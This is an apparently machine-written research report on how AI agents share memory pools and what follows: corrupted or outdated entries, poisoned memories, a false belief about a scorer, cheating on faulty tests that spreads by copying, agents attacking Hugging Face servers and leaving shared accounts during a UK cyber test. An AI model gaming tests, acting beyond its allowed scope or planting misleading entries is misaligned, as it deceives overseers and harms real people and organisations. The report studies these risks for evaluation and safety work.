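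Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, tested a pool whose entries decayed. Three agents, running models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Google in different combinations, shared a text store for 100 cycles. They began each cycle with no memory of earlier ones and only an instruction to "explore and play" and to continue their work. They could also send each other messages. Letters and digits in older entries gradually turned into random characters, and the software deleted each entry after about 16 cycles. Text lasted longer only if an agent read it and wrote it again.

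Names and themes lasted longer in the stories and imaginary worlds the agents wrote. Across ten runs, Jones and Hauert found that agents managed the store in three ways. In some runs, agents kept adding to a few large entries, so 38 to 52 percent of the stored text they read was corrupted. In others, they wrote new entries each cycle and put the cycle number in the entry names, which reduced the corrupted share to between 5 and 18 percent.

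In the remaining two runs, agents created hundreds of entries with descriptive names and never read around 40 percent of what they wrote. The software did not corrupt names, so the list of names itself worked as a memory.

This experiment had no task to score and no isolated agents for comparison. It is therefore evidence that agents can maintain a pool without being asked to, but it doesn't show whether the pool made them more capable. The agents also needed the store for their own work, because they kept no memory of earlier cycles, whether their own or other agents'.

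### Where pools helped little

Pools gave limited help on the hardest tasks. With one answer per question, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 each got the same number of GAIA questions right at the highest difficulty level with Agent KB as without it. In Park and colleagues' experiment, teams of five never solved 21 of the 25 games, and the other four account for the entire difference in solved games between teams and isolated agents. On 7 games, the teams made slightly less progress on average than the best of five isolated agents.

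Sharing also added little on problems where one agent could do well alone. On CORAL's standard tasks, agents wrote only about one note or skill for every 20 attempts, and attempts that used them succeeded 2 percentage points more often. With the open model MiniMax M2.5, four agents beat a single agent by less than 3 percent on 7 of 11 tasks.

Teams take time to benefit from sharing. Isolated agents were ahead on the puzzle games until each had produced about 400,000 tokens, and on the digit program for about the first hour.

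A pool's contents can matter as much as having a pool at all. Xu and colleagues also tested giving the model undistilled logs of earlier attempts. This raised the maths score slightly, from 57.0 to 60.2 percent, but lowered the score on every other test. Success on the planning tasks fell from 62.8 to 39.4 percent. When Tang and colleagues replaced Agent KB's distilled entries with raw logs, about half of its gain disappeared.

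An apparent gain may have nothing to do with the entries. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* found that agents with its library scored higher than agents without it in all four types of software tested. But in the word processor Writer, the agents with the library were already well ahead during the warm-up period, when the library was still empty.

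## False, outdated and harmful entries

A wrong note can cost an agent more time than a correct one saves. Suppose a note about the invoicing program saves its reader 10 steps if it is true. If it is false, the reader changes a setting that was fine, sees new failures, and spends 30 steps tracing them back to the note. Let *p* be the share of notes that are true, *g* the steps a true note saves and *l* the steps a false one costs. An agent that follows every note gains an average of *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* steps per note, which is positive only if

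*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a true note saves 10 steps (*g* = 10) and a false one wastes 30 (*l* = 30), following notes saves steps on average only when more than 75 percent of them are true. If 60 percent are true, the agent loses an average of 6 steps per note. The threshold is much lower when the agent discovers mistakes quickly. If a false note wastes only 5 steps, more than a third of the notes have to be true.

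An agent can also check a note before relying on it. If a check takes *c* steps and always exposes a false note, the average gain is *pg* − *c*, so using the pool helps on average when *p* > *c*/*g*. A two-step check lowers the threshold in the example from 75 to 20 percent. Following notes without checking is better than checking them only if more than about 93 percent are true.

Agents don't always use the notes they have. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) counted 55 episodes in which a memory system gave an agent the correct, current value. The agent acted on it in only 30 of them. If an agent ignores notes at random, the benefit of true notes and the harm from false ones shrink by the same proportion, so the break-even share does not change.

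### A false belief about the scorer

A pool of entries can mislead its readers even if no agent lies. The agents on the OpenAI message board read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check a transcript of each run and reject any flag obtained by an unintended route. Their instructions supported this conclusion by warning that other approaches would fail. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check.

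New agents picked up the mistaken belief about the scorer from the board. When PHASEONE10841 handed over its work, it told its successor that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL". Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would look for the flag's first appearance in the transcript. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. Most of the board's large projects, and eventually the attack on Hugging Face, grew out of this mistake.

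The belief also made sacrifices seem minor. One agent urged another to go through with a risky experiment, arguing that a poisoned agent had "NO scoring value loss", although the flag it had seen would probably have been enough to pass.

The board did correct some other mistakes. Agents first blamed their container resets on a memory shortage, but dropped this theory when others reported resets without one. They also soon disproved one agent's prediction of when the next resets would come. Any agent could observe whether a reset had happened, but an agent's run ended when it submitted its flag, so it could not report that the flag had passed. PHASEONE[big] hoped that volunteers' experiments would reveal the result of a submission, but METR describes none that did. The false belief lasted partly because the agents that could have disproved it were no longer running.

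### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an agent is four times as likely to write it down if it is true. One note raises the probability that the claim is true to 80 percent, and three independent notes raise it to about 98 percent. If two of the three agents copied their notes from the first, the probability should stay at 80 percent. A later agent that sees three notes may be unable to tell whether they are independent.

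In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested how language models handle copies by showing four models news reports containing false claims about invented people and asking whether each claim was true. The table shows how many of the 80 false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
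|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Identical copies clearly increased acceptance for Llama and phi4. The increases for the Gemini models were too small to be statistically significant, though Flash's acceptance rate had little room to rise. The models accepted true claims about invented people roughly as often as false ones. Llama accepted fewer false claims with ten copies (44 percent) than with three. All four models are older than the agents on the OpenAI board.

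Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected identical copies when told they shared a source, but without that note it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. This matters for shared pools because agents often summarise what they read in their own words. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) points out that repeated summarising can hide a common source. In its experiment with a shared feed, agents accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when they took a majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

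In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how false claims in a shared memory affect later answers. Teams of six agents read invented source material and wrote claims to the memory over six rounds. A separate agent then answered questions using only that memory. When the memory held one false claim and no true claim about the same matter, the answering agent repeated the false one in 97 to 99 percent of tests, depending on the model. It had no other source, so this is close to a worst case. When the memory also held a true claim, 15 percent of answers gave only the false value and 29 percent gave both. With three or more false claims and a single true one, 42 percent gave only the false value.

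Filtering out copies without losing good entries is difficult, and even a perfect filter for copies can let in false claims that independent sources support. In tests by Li and colleagues, rules that required independent sources accepted 12 to 31 percent of the false claims but only 5 to 13 percent of the true ones. They also tried a rule that had perfect information about which sources were copies. It rejected every copy, but when two independent sources supported a claim, it accepted 95 percent of the false claims and 90 percent of the true ones.

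Repetition doesn't necessarily create new errors, though. When Li and colleagues stopped teams of Claude Opus 5 agents from reading the shared memory, claims per trial fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but the number of false entries across 60 trials hardly changed, at 27 compared with 28. Most of the false claims came from the source material, and reading the memory mainly led the agents to repeat claims already in it.

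### When a store fills with its own mistakes

An agent can also mislead itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, had a single agent answer questions using a random sample of entries from a store, then add each answer to the store as a new entry. Nothing was ever deleted. If a share *f* of the *n* entries is false, and the next answer has a chance *G*(*f*) of being false, each new entry changes the false share by roughly

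(*G*(*f*) − *f*) / *n*.

Suppose 60 of a store's 100 entries are false. If the agent's next answer has an 80 percent chance of being false, the false share tends to grow, and later samples will contain more false entries. If the chance is only 40 percent, the share tends to shrink. Most of the stores ended up either nearly clean or nearly all false. All 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs ended with a mostly false store.

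Chen and colleagues tried checking new entries for consistency, but this made the problem worse because the check favoured the false majority and rejected corrections. Adding verified entries helped, and their timing mattered more than their number.

Many of these stores started out 90 percent false, which is probably far worse than most real ones. When every entry in the sample was false, the models copied the error 71 percent of the time for the real-world facts they knew least about and 41 percent of the time for those they knew best. The results also depend on drawing entries at random. When stores instead returned the entries most similar to the question, the share that became mostly false changed by 50 percentage points.

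Copies also make it harder to remove an error. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied agents that used shared message boards to schedule meetings. Hostile agents repeatedly posted that a participant would be travelling all week. Chidichimo took 220 cases in which an agent had believed this and asked the same agent again. With the whole conversation in view, 58 percent of the answers were false. Deleting the most influential message reduced this only to 50 percent, because other messages made the same claim. Deleting the whole group of messages supporting the claim reduced it to 2 percent.

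### Entries that go out of date

A note that was true when an agent wrote it can become false before another agent reads it. For example, if a developer changes the invoicing program so that its tests need local time, the line in NOTES about universal time becomes misleading.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated outdated entries with a program that had to choose the right tool for each of a series of tasks. An append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, helped as long as the same tools kept working. After the researchers reversed which tools worked, the program succeeded on 21 percent of tasks with append-only memory and 31 percent with no memory. The gap was similar when the programs worked on real files. In another test, where users' preferences changed, the success rates were 14 percent with append-only memory and 84 percent with none.

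Letting new entries replace old ones did not help with the tools, where success was again 21 percent. This memory recorded only successes, so the outdated entry kept leading the program to the wrong tool until the program found one that worked. Zhou and colleagues' own system, TEPA, also counts failures, and moves an entry out of use and into an archive when its recent success rate falls below about a third. With this rule, the program succeeded on 95 percent of tasks after the reversal.

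Zhou and colleagues derive a condition for when memory does harm. Let ξ be the chance that the program retrieves an outdated entry, η the chance that it then follows the entry, and *b* the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory is worse than none if

ξη > *b*.

The tool and preference tests used programs with fixed rules rather than language models. A language model might have a lower η, because it can detect that an entry is old or that a newer one contradicts it.

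Language models do not reliably use the current version of a fact when their memory also holds an outdated one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when its memory held the current fact and an unrelated one. It answered only 33 correctly when an outdated version of the fact replaced the unrelated one, even though the prompt stated which version was newer. Qwen3, a newer model, answered 65 correctly with the same outdated facts present.

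Outdated entries can also be worse than none for a language model. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested models that had to find their way around a map with deadly squares. When GPT-4o relied on an outdated memory of the map, it reached its goal in 14.4 percent of trials and died in 74.4 percent. With no memory, it reached its goal in 28.8 percent and died in 28.0 percent. Removing the outdated entries before the model used its memory raised the success rate by 18 to 24 percentage points. This test used a perfect list of the outdated entries, but a trained checker that read the entries did almost as well.

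Correcting the original entry may not be enough if other entries depend on it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) corrected a fact in an agent's memory but left in place a conclusion the agent had drawn from the old version. The agent then answered 90.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 99.6 percent when the conclusion was also removed. In the invoicing project, somebody might correct NOTES but overlook the script that still sets the clock to universal time. The problem is larger in a shared pool, where the person making the correction may not know about the agent that holds the conclusion. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent memory, notes that a retraction must reach every derived copy and that studies of shared memory rarely measure whether it does.

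### Names and signatures

An author's name on the OpenAI board was just part of the text, so readers could not rely on it when deciding whether to trust an entry. At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name, which had set off an unwanted action. Another agent realised that anyone could post under any name and suspected that someone was doing so maliciously.

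An agent called CDA23, which was coordinating much of the work that day, responded by signing a message. To sign a message, an agent creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It uses the secret key to compute a signature from the message's exact text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. Before the day was over, 19 or more agents had published keys of their own, and METR counted 429 signed messages. These were under 1 percent of the board's roughly 63,000 text messages, though signing had only just begun.

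A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed that exact text. If CDA23 keeps its key secret, readers can tell that two signed messages came from the same source and can detect any change to either. But the signature cannot show who first claimed the name. Another agent could have published a key as CDA23 before the real one did, since nothing tied the name to a particular agent. The note-sharing service Soapstones deals with this by letting only humans create pseudonyms and having its server add the signatures.

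A signature also does not show that a message is true or still current. An agent could have signed the false claim about the scorer believing it. Someone could also repost a signed instruction to proceed after circumstances had changed, unless the signed text said when it applied.

Signatures also help only if readers check them, since an unchecked signature is no better than an ordinary name. Several agents on the board did check, and one agreed to a plan after verifying the messages behind it. Another agent considered checking a signature but ran the script without doing so, then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation.

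### Poisoned entries

Someone who wants to mislead agents may only need to add an entry to a memory or pool that the agents read, which is called poisoning it. The entry may state something false, or it may contain an instruction that an agent mistakes for part of its task. It can keep misleading agents long after its author has gone, including agents the author knew nothing about.

*Always-On Agents* describes this kind of spread as the characteristic failure of shared memory. It cites research on how one compromised entry passes from agent to agent, and a study in which a biased evaluator's judgements, stored in records of past work, influenced later agents. In that study, no level of contamination was low enough to be safe. The second case needs no attacker. The two look much the same to a reader, but an attacker can design an entry to pass the checks.

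The best ordinary filter that Li and colleagues tested admitted only claims from authoritative types of source. With this filter, the answering agents adopted false claims in 6 to 9 percent of trials. But the filter relied on source labels being accurate, and when a reworded false claim carried an authoritative label, the agents adopted it in 70 percent of trials.

An entry can be true and still mislead. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* studied true pieces of information that lead readers to infer a connection nobody has verified. Checking each piece separately would reveal no error. The paper suggests recording which pieces support a conclusion and which connections an agent has added, so that later agents can tell evidence from interpretation. These records would also help with honest mistakes, but an attacker with write access might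 falsify them.

### Cheating that spreads by example

An accurate entry can still do harm. For example, an agent might leave code that cheats on a faulty test. A later agent that copies the code passes the test, but the person who asked for the work gets a program that does not do its job. The break-even rule does not count this harm because it includes only the later agent's gains and losses.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code just to satisfy them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. Agents in teams could open a record of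 their teammates' code from the previous round, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. The software accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including code from agents that cheated.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Only the teams' instructions stated that the software would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and Vaid attributes the difference to that sentence. When lone agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who worked without it.

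Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap could be because some problems were easier to cheat on, since the cheats came from the teams themselves. Vaid therefore also controlled how many accepted cheats appeared in the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in the same model and from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1.

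Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred later agents from cheating. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68 percent of agents still copied it, down from 96 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid considers two explanations, that agents treat acceptance as permission and that the code shows them how to cheat. Both probably contribute, because agents copied the same code less often when it was marked as rejected, but many still copied it.

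A teammate's warning in the team chat worked much better before the software had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share at that later round was 12 percent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. That comparison may overstate the neighbours' influence, because if a network's problem led many agents to cheat independently, those agents would also be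 more likely to have cheating neighbours.

There is less evidence that agents keep cheating once the example is gone. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record cheated, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. In these experiments, agents spread cheating mostly by showing each other code that cheated, and little through their notes.

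The results come mainly from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for 16,129 of the agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Other models may behave differently; Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists bad examples in one setting may follow them in another.

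## What shared pools do to tests of AI systems

Developers usually test a model by running it many times and reporting the share of runs that pass. They treat the runs as independent. If runs can read each other's traces, the reported share may be wrong, and it is less precise than the number of runs suggests.

Whether a score is too high or too low depends on what the developer says it measures. Suppose a model passes 30 percent of its tasks when its runs are isolated and 55 percent when they can read notes from earlier runs. If notes leak between runs and the developer reports 55 percent as a single agent's ability, the score is too high. A developer that isolates every run and reports 30 percent as what customers should expect understates the performance for customers whose agents share files, caches and repositories.

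### When one run affects the next

*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) counts runs separately only if no run changes another's starting conditions or outcome in a way that affects the result. Runs that meet this condition can still resemble each other. If isolated copies of a model all fail for the same reason, their runs are separate trials that reveal the same weakness.

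To demonstrate the problem, Casheekar and Tangirala replayed fixed tool calls in pairs of runs, with no model involved. The first run asked a service to store a value. The second run started with fresh files but used the same service. If the first run's value arrived late, it replaced the second run's value and made that run fail. Of 200 pairs, 150 had a delay, and the second run failed in all 150. This never happened when each run stored its values under separate names, or when the software waited for the first run's request to finish, restored the service and checked it before starting the second run. The researchers chose the delays, so these counts don't measure how common the problem is. The failures show that giving each run fresh files is not enough to keep runs separate, and that a leak can lower a score as well as raise it.

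Some measures make sense only when runs are independent. One measure of reliability, pass^*k*, is the probability that *k* independent attempts all succeed. If an agent passes 80 percent of the time, four independent attempts all succeed about 41 percent of the time. If the last three attempts copy the first, all four succeed 80 percent of the time. The agent would look much more reliable, although it is no better at the task.

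Outsiders often cannot tell whether a test keeps its runs separate. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten agent tests. The documentation for eight clearly stated what was reset or deliberately kept between runs, but for only three did it give clear evidence that runs could count as separate. The reviewers chose the ten tests deliberately and could not see private safeguards. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public test set-ups and found that supposedly independent runs can share channels.

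### A hundred runs that count as five

The loss of precision has a standard formula. If the results of any two of *n* runs have correlation *r*, the runs carry as much information about the average pass rate as

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent runs. This number is the effective sample size. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated samples from a model. Each run passes with probability *s*, so its result has variance *s*(1 − *s*). The variance of the total number of passes is the sum of these *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*(1 − *s*). The total is therefore 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent runs.

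With 100 runs and a correlation *r* of 0.2, the effective sample size is 100/20.8, or about 5. Increasing the number of runs in the same pool to 1,000 still gives about 5, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*.

Even a correlation of 0.2 can mean large differences in pass rate between groups. Suppose each group has 100 agents that share a store. In half of the groups, an early agent posts a correct answer and 72 percent of the agents pass. In the other half, an early agent posts a wrong answer and 28 percent pass. The average pass rate across groups is 50 percent, and the correlation is about 0.2. A developer who tests only one group will see a score near 72 or 28 percent. The usual margin of error for 100 runs is about 9 percentage points, so the developer's confidence interval will probably miss the true average of 50 percent.

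The developer also cannot estimate *r* from that one group, since there is no second group to compare it with. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a way to calculate standard errors when questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the ordinary one. The same method works for agents that share stores, but only if the developer runs several groups, each with its own store.

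The correlation may also change as agents interact. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to teams and notes that language-model agents tend to conform to one another. A team of any size counts as one agent if its members always give the same answer.

Correlation is a particular problem for safety tests that look for rare failures because, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, it makes a result of zero failures more likely. If a model misbehaves in 3 percent of runs, 100 independent runs have about a 5 percent chance of showing no misbehaviour. With a correlation of 0.2, the chance rises to about two-thirds under a standard statistical model of correlated results, because the failures are concentrated in a few groups. A clean result from one group of agents with a shared store is therefore weak evidence that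 the model is safe.

### Answers found during the test

A larger sample makes a score more precise, but it does not correct a score inflated by agents finding the answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a 2025 study by Han, Mankikar and colleagues from the company Scale AI, measured this inflation in agents that search the web. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search returns material from the test itself that gives clues to an answer.

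The researchers ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on three tests. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The researchers logged every source an agent retrieved and marked a question as contaminated if any source was a copy of the test on Hugging Face. They marked about 3.4 percent of questions as contaminated on Humanity's Last Exam, about 1 percent on SimpleQA, and 2 to 4 percent on GPQA.

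On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the agents scored over 20 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the others. Contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent, which is good evidence that the copies had helped. On GPQA, the researchers compared contaminated questions with the rest and found no clear gain from finding a copy.

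The effect on a whole test depends on how many runs find an answer and how much it helps them. If *e* is the share of runs that find one and *d* is the resulting rise in their chance of passing, then

inflation = *e* × *d*.

If the 15 percent drop means percentage points, the leaks inflate scores on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point (3.4 percent of 15). Han and colleagues argue that even small leaks matter when leading models score close together. They searched only for copies on Hugging Face, so other websites could have added to the effect.

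A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much more exposure on older tests. It used six sets of medical questions and distinguished between finding a link to the test, finding a question's wording or source, and finding a question with its answer. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, Alibaba's Tongyi agent found nearly a quarter of the questions with their answers. Its provisional answers were 19 percent correct just before such a discovery and 79 percent correct just after. Some of this increase comes from the scoring method, which counted a step without an answer as wrong.

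Agents that retrieved a link to the test did better on four of the six tests and worse on the other two. The study's headline figure, inflation of up to 4 percent, may overstate the effect. It matches a comparison on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Tongyi scored 24.8 percent overall and 20.8 percent on questions for which it found no trace of the test. But Tongyi found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, enough to change its score by at most 2 points. The rest of the gap could come from differences in how hard the questions were.

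Finding answers also adds little to the score of an agent that already knows them. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a US medical licensing test, but it scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without. The same exposure could raise scores much more on a hard test. For example, if a model passed 10 percent of tasks alone and 90 percent after finding an answer, and 60 percent of runs found one, its score would rise by 48 points.

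The answers in these two studies appear to have come mostly from people who uploaded tests or exam questions. Agents can also leak answers, as they did on the German wiki. Han and colleagues warn that published logs of agents' searches can spread test questions further, although they released their own so that others could check the results.

Leaks between agents may inflate scores more than these studies measured, because agents look for help on tasks they cannot solve alone. For example, the agents on the OpenAI board could work out flags for tasks they had not solved, but nobody has published how many submitted one, so the inflation in that test is unknown.

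### Traces left during a UK safety test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026 that its test runs had not been separate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks, one existing and one new. In 10 of the runs, agents acted outside the test's scope, and some of these actions were directed at real people and organisations.

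In a UK cyber test, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also created a shared pool of accounts and files, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* identifies the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and reports that the agent deliberately left access to its account for other agents on the same test.

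AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems but had deliberately given them internet access. Wiping the machines between runs would not have removed the messages, because they were on a public website. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

The incident shows that runs influenced each other, but not that this inflated any score. AISI's account does not report how many later agents used the material or whether it helped them pass. If it did help, a comparison of the two networks could favour whichever one AISI tested later.

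When Casheekar and Tangirala reversed the order of their paired runs, the interference disappeared because nothing had been written yet. A developer can similarly get an early warning of such a leak by comparing runs of the same task that started early with those that started late. If the runs are isolated and nothing else has changed, the late ones should not do better. This check can miss a leak, though, for example if agents share wrong answers as often as right ones.

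### What isolated tests leave out

Strictly isolating agents during tests prevents inflated scores, but it also removes help that the same model may have in ordinary use. On the hardest AppWorld scenarios, for example, guidelines from earlier runs more than doubled a GPT-4.1 agent's success rate. A customer whose agents kept such guidelines would get much better performance than the isolated test measured.

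No standard correction can turn a model's score when tested alone into an estimate of how it will perform when agents share information. In the experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, a message board helped Gemini 4 Argon a great deal and Claude Fable 5.1 hardly at all. Two models that score equally when tested alone could therefore perform very differently in a company that gives its agents a common workspace.

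Tests of isolated runs could understate a model's abilities most on tasks that need several unlikely discoveries, because a single run almost never makes them all. A developer who ran only such tests might conclude that the model couldn't do these tasks.

Developers have reason to expect more sharing between agents. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that agents were taking on more tasks in shared codebases and other social systems. The company had begun to study how agents interact there but was still uncertain what those interactions would look like at scale.

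### One test with three kinds of store

A developer can give the same tasks to three sets of runs to measure both what one agent does alone and what agents do when they have a pool.

| Condition | What a run can read | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated stores | Only its own entries | Individual capability |
| Shared store, empty at the start | Entries from its own group | Pooled capability without earlier notes |
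| Shared store, already filled | Entries from its own group and from earlier runs | Pooled capability with earlier notes |

The model, instructions, tools and budget should be the same throughout. Isolated runs still need a private store, as in the Tampere experiment.

Suppose the pass rate is 30 percent for isolated agents, 38 percent for agents that share information during the work, and 55 percent for agents that also have notes from earlier runs. Sharing during the work then adds 8 points, and the notes add another 17. If a leak exposed supposedly isolated runs to the same notes, their score could be up to 25 points too high. A customer whose agents had a similar pool might see a similar improvement over the isolated score.

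A test meant to estimate how much a leak could inflate a score should use notes that earlier runs left while working on the same tasks. A test meant to estimate performance in ordinary use should use notes from different tasks of the same kind, so that agents can reuse methods but cannot copy answers.

A developer could also check for copying by changing some of the answers in a second copy of the filled store. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) makes a similar comparison between the effects of giving an agent a correct value and a matching incorrect one. Agents that copy will submit the wrong answers, while agents that solve the tasks themselves should mostly ignore the changes.

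The developer also has to decide how many runs share each store. For groups of *m* runs, the effective sample size is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). The table shows the result for 100 runs if *r* is 0.2 within each group.

| Arrangement | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 100 isolated runs | 100 |
| 20 stores with 5 runs each | 56 |
| 4 stores with 25 runs each | 17 |
| 1 store with 100 runs | 5 |

With 20 stores of five runs in each shared condition, the 25-point difference in the example would be about three times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence. The 8-point difference would be about equal to its standard error, so the developer would need roughly four times as many runs to tell it from chance. Miller's advice to compare results question by question would help, since some tasks are harder in every condition. For ordinary coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results*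 (2026) finds that ranking set-ups takes tens of runs. Tests of agents that share would probably need tens of stores.

In the third condition, each group's store should also come from different earlier runs. If all 20 groups received copies of the same store, one unusually good or bad note could affect every group, and the developer would mainly learn how useful that store was.

Small groups give more precise results, but they may miss what happens in large ones. Five agents are unlikely to develop the mailboxes and division of labour that appeared among about 1,200 agents on the OpenAI board. To study pools of that size, a developer has to either run several, which may cost too much, or accept that a single large pool is only one observation.

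## Is uncontrolled accumulation of knowledge dangerous?

Developers usually test how dangerous a model is before they release it, and assume that its abilities will stay the same until somebody trains it further. That assumption may fail if agents can pool what they learn. The argument that this is dangerous has five premises:

1. Agents read and write shared traces without being asked to.
2. The traces, or the habit of using them, outlast single runs.
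3. A shared pool lets a group do more than tests of its members would predict.
4. Some of what accumulates is harmful, such as working exploits (methods of breaking into software), credentials or ways to cheat.
5. The people responsible often do not know that the pool exists.

If all five hold for the same system, dangerous capability can grow there without any new model and without anyone deciding that it should.

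Suppose fifty agents look after the shop's invoicing program. One of them gets a permission error, finds an administrator's password in an old settings file, and writes in NOTES that the password makes the error go away. A month later, an agent whose only task is to tidy up reports gets the same error, reads NOTES and uses the password. It can now change customers' payment details. Nobody decided to give it that access, and testing the model on an empty machine would not have revealed the problem.

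The attack on Hugging Face is the closest real case. From 8 to 13 July, the agents went from asking each other for ideas to running commands on another company's servers, with no change to their weights. This one case shows that this can happen, but its likelihood elsewhere depends on how widely each premise holds.

### A taxonomy of multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described this kind of danger before the 2026 incidents. It distinguished three ways in which groups of agents can fail. Agents can fail to cooperate when they have the same goal (miscoordination) or different goals (conflict), and they can cooperate where people do not want them to (collusion), for example in a market where they should compete. The OpenAI board was closest to collusion, since OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation.

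The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table are from 2026, after the taxonomy appeared.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Example from a shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents lack information that others have | Agents that could have corrected the false belief about OpenAI's scorer had already finished |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents changes the whole group | Cheating spread through networks of 256 agents after one planted cheat |
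| Selection pressures | Training or selection favours unwanted behaviour | Training can reward agents for reading other agents' answers |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions to each other form feedback loops | Agents' overlapping activity overloaded OpenAI's package service |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises or build reputations | Anyone on the OpenAI board could post under any name |
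| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that its members lack | Agents combined partial findings from many runs |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new kinds of attack and new weak points | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face |

Emergent agency is the factor most relevant to shared pools. Hammond and colleagues warn that a group may overcome limits that keep its members safe, such as a lack of long-term memory. A shared pool supplies that memory. They distinguish emergence, where the whole has properties that none of its parts has, from mere accumulation, but a pool can be dangerous in either case. For example, the password in NOTES gives an agent access it should not have, even though it adds no new skill.

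A paper written in early 2025 reported no known case in which collective agency among advanced AI agents posed an obvious risk. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of an automated group of agents acting offensively without authorisation.

### Do agents share without being asked?

In the Tampere experiment, GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in every world. Agents have also shared traces on OpenAI's package service, on public wikis and during the UK government's cyber test of an Anthropic model. Fortune reports that researchers believe the agents on the newly discovered websites, which had permission to use the web, belonged to a different group from the Hugging Face attackers for that reason. A single faulty set-up therefore cannot explain all the cases.

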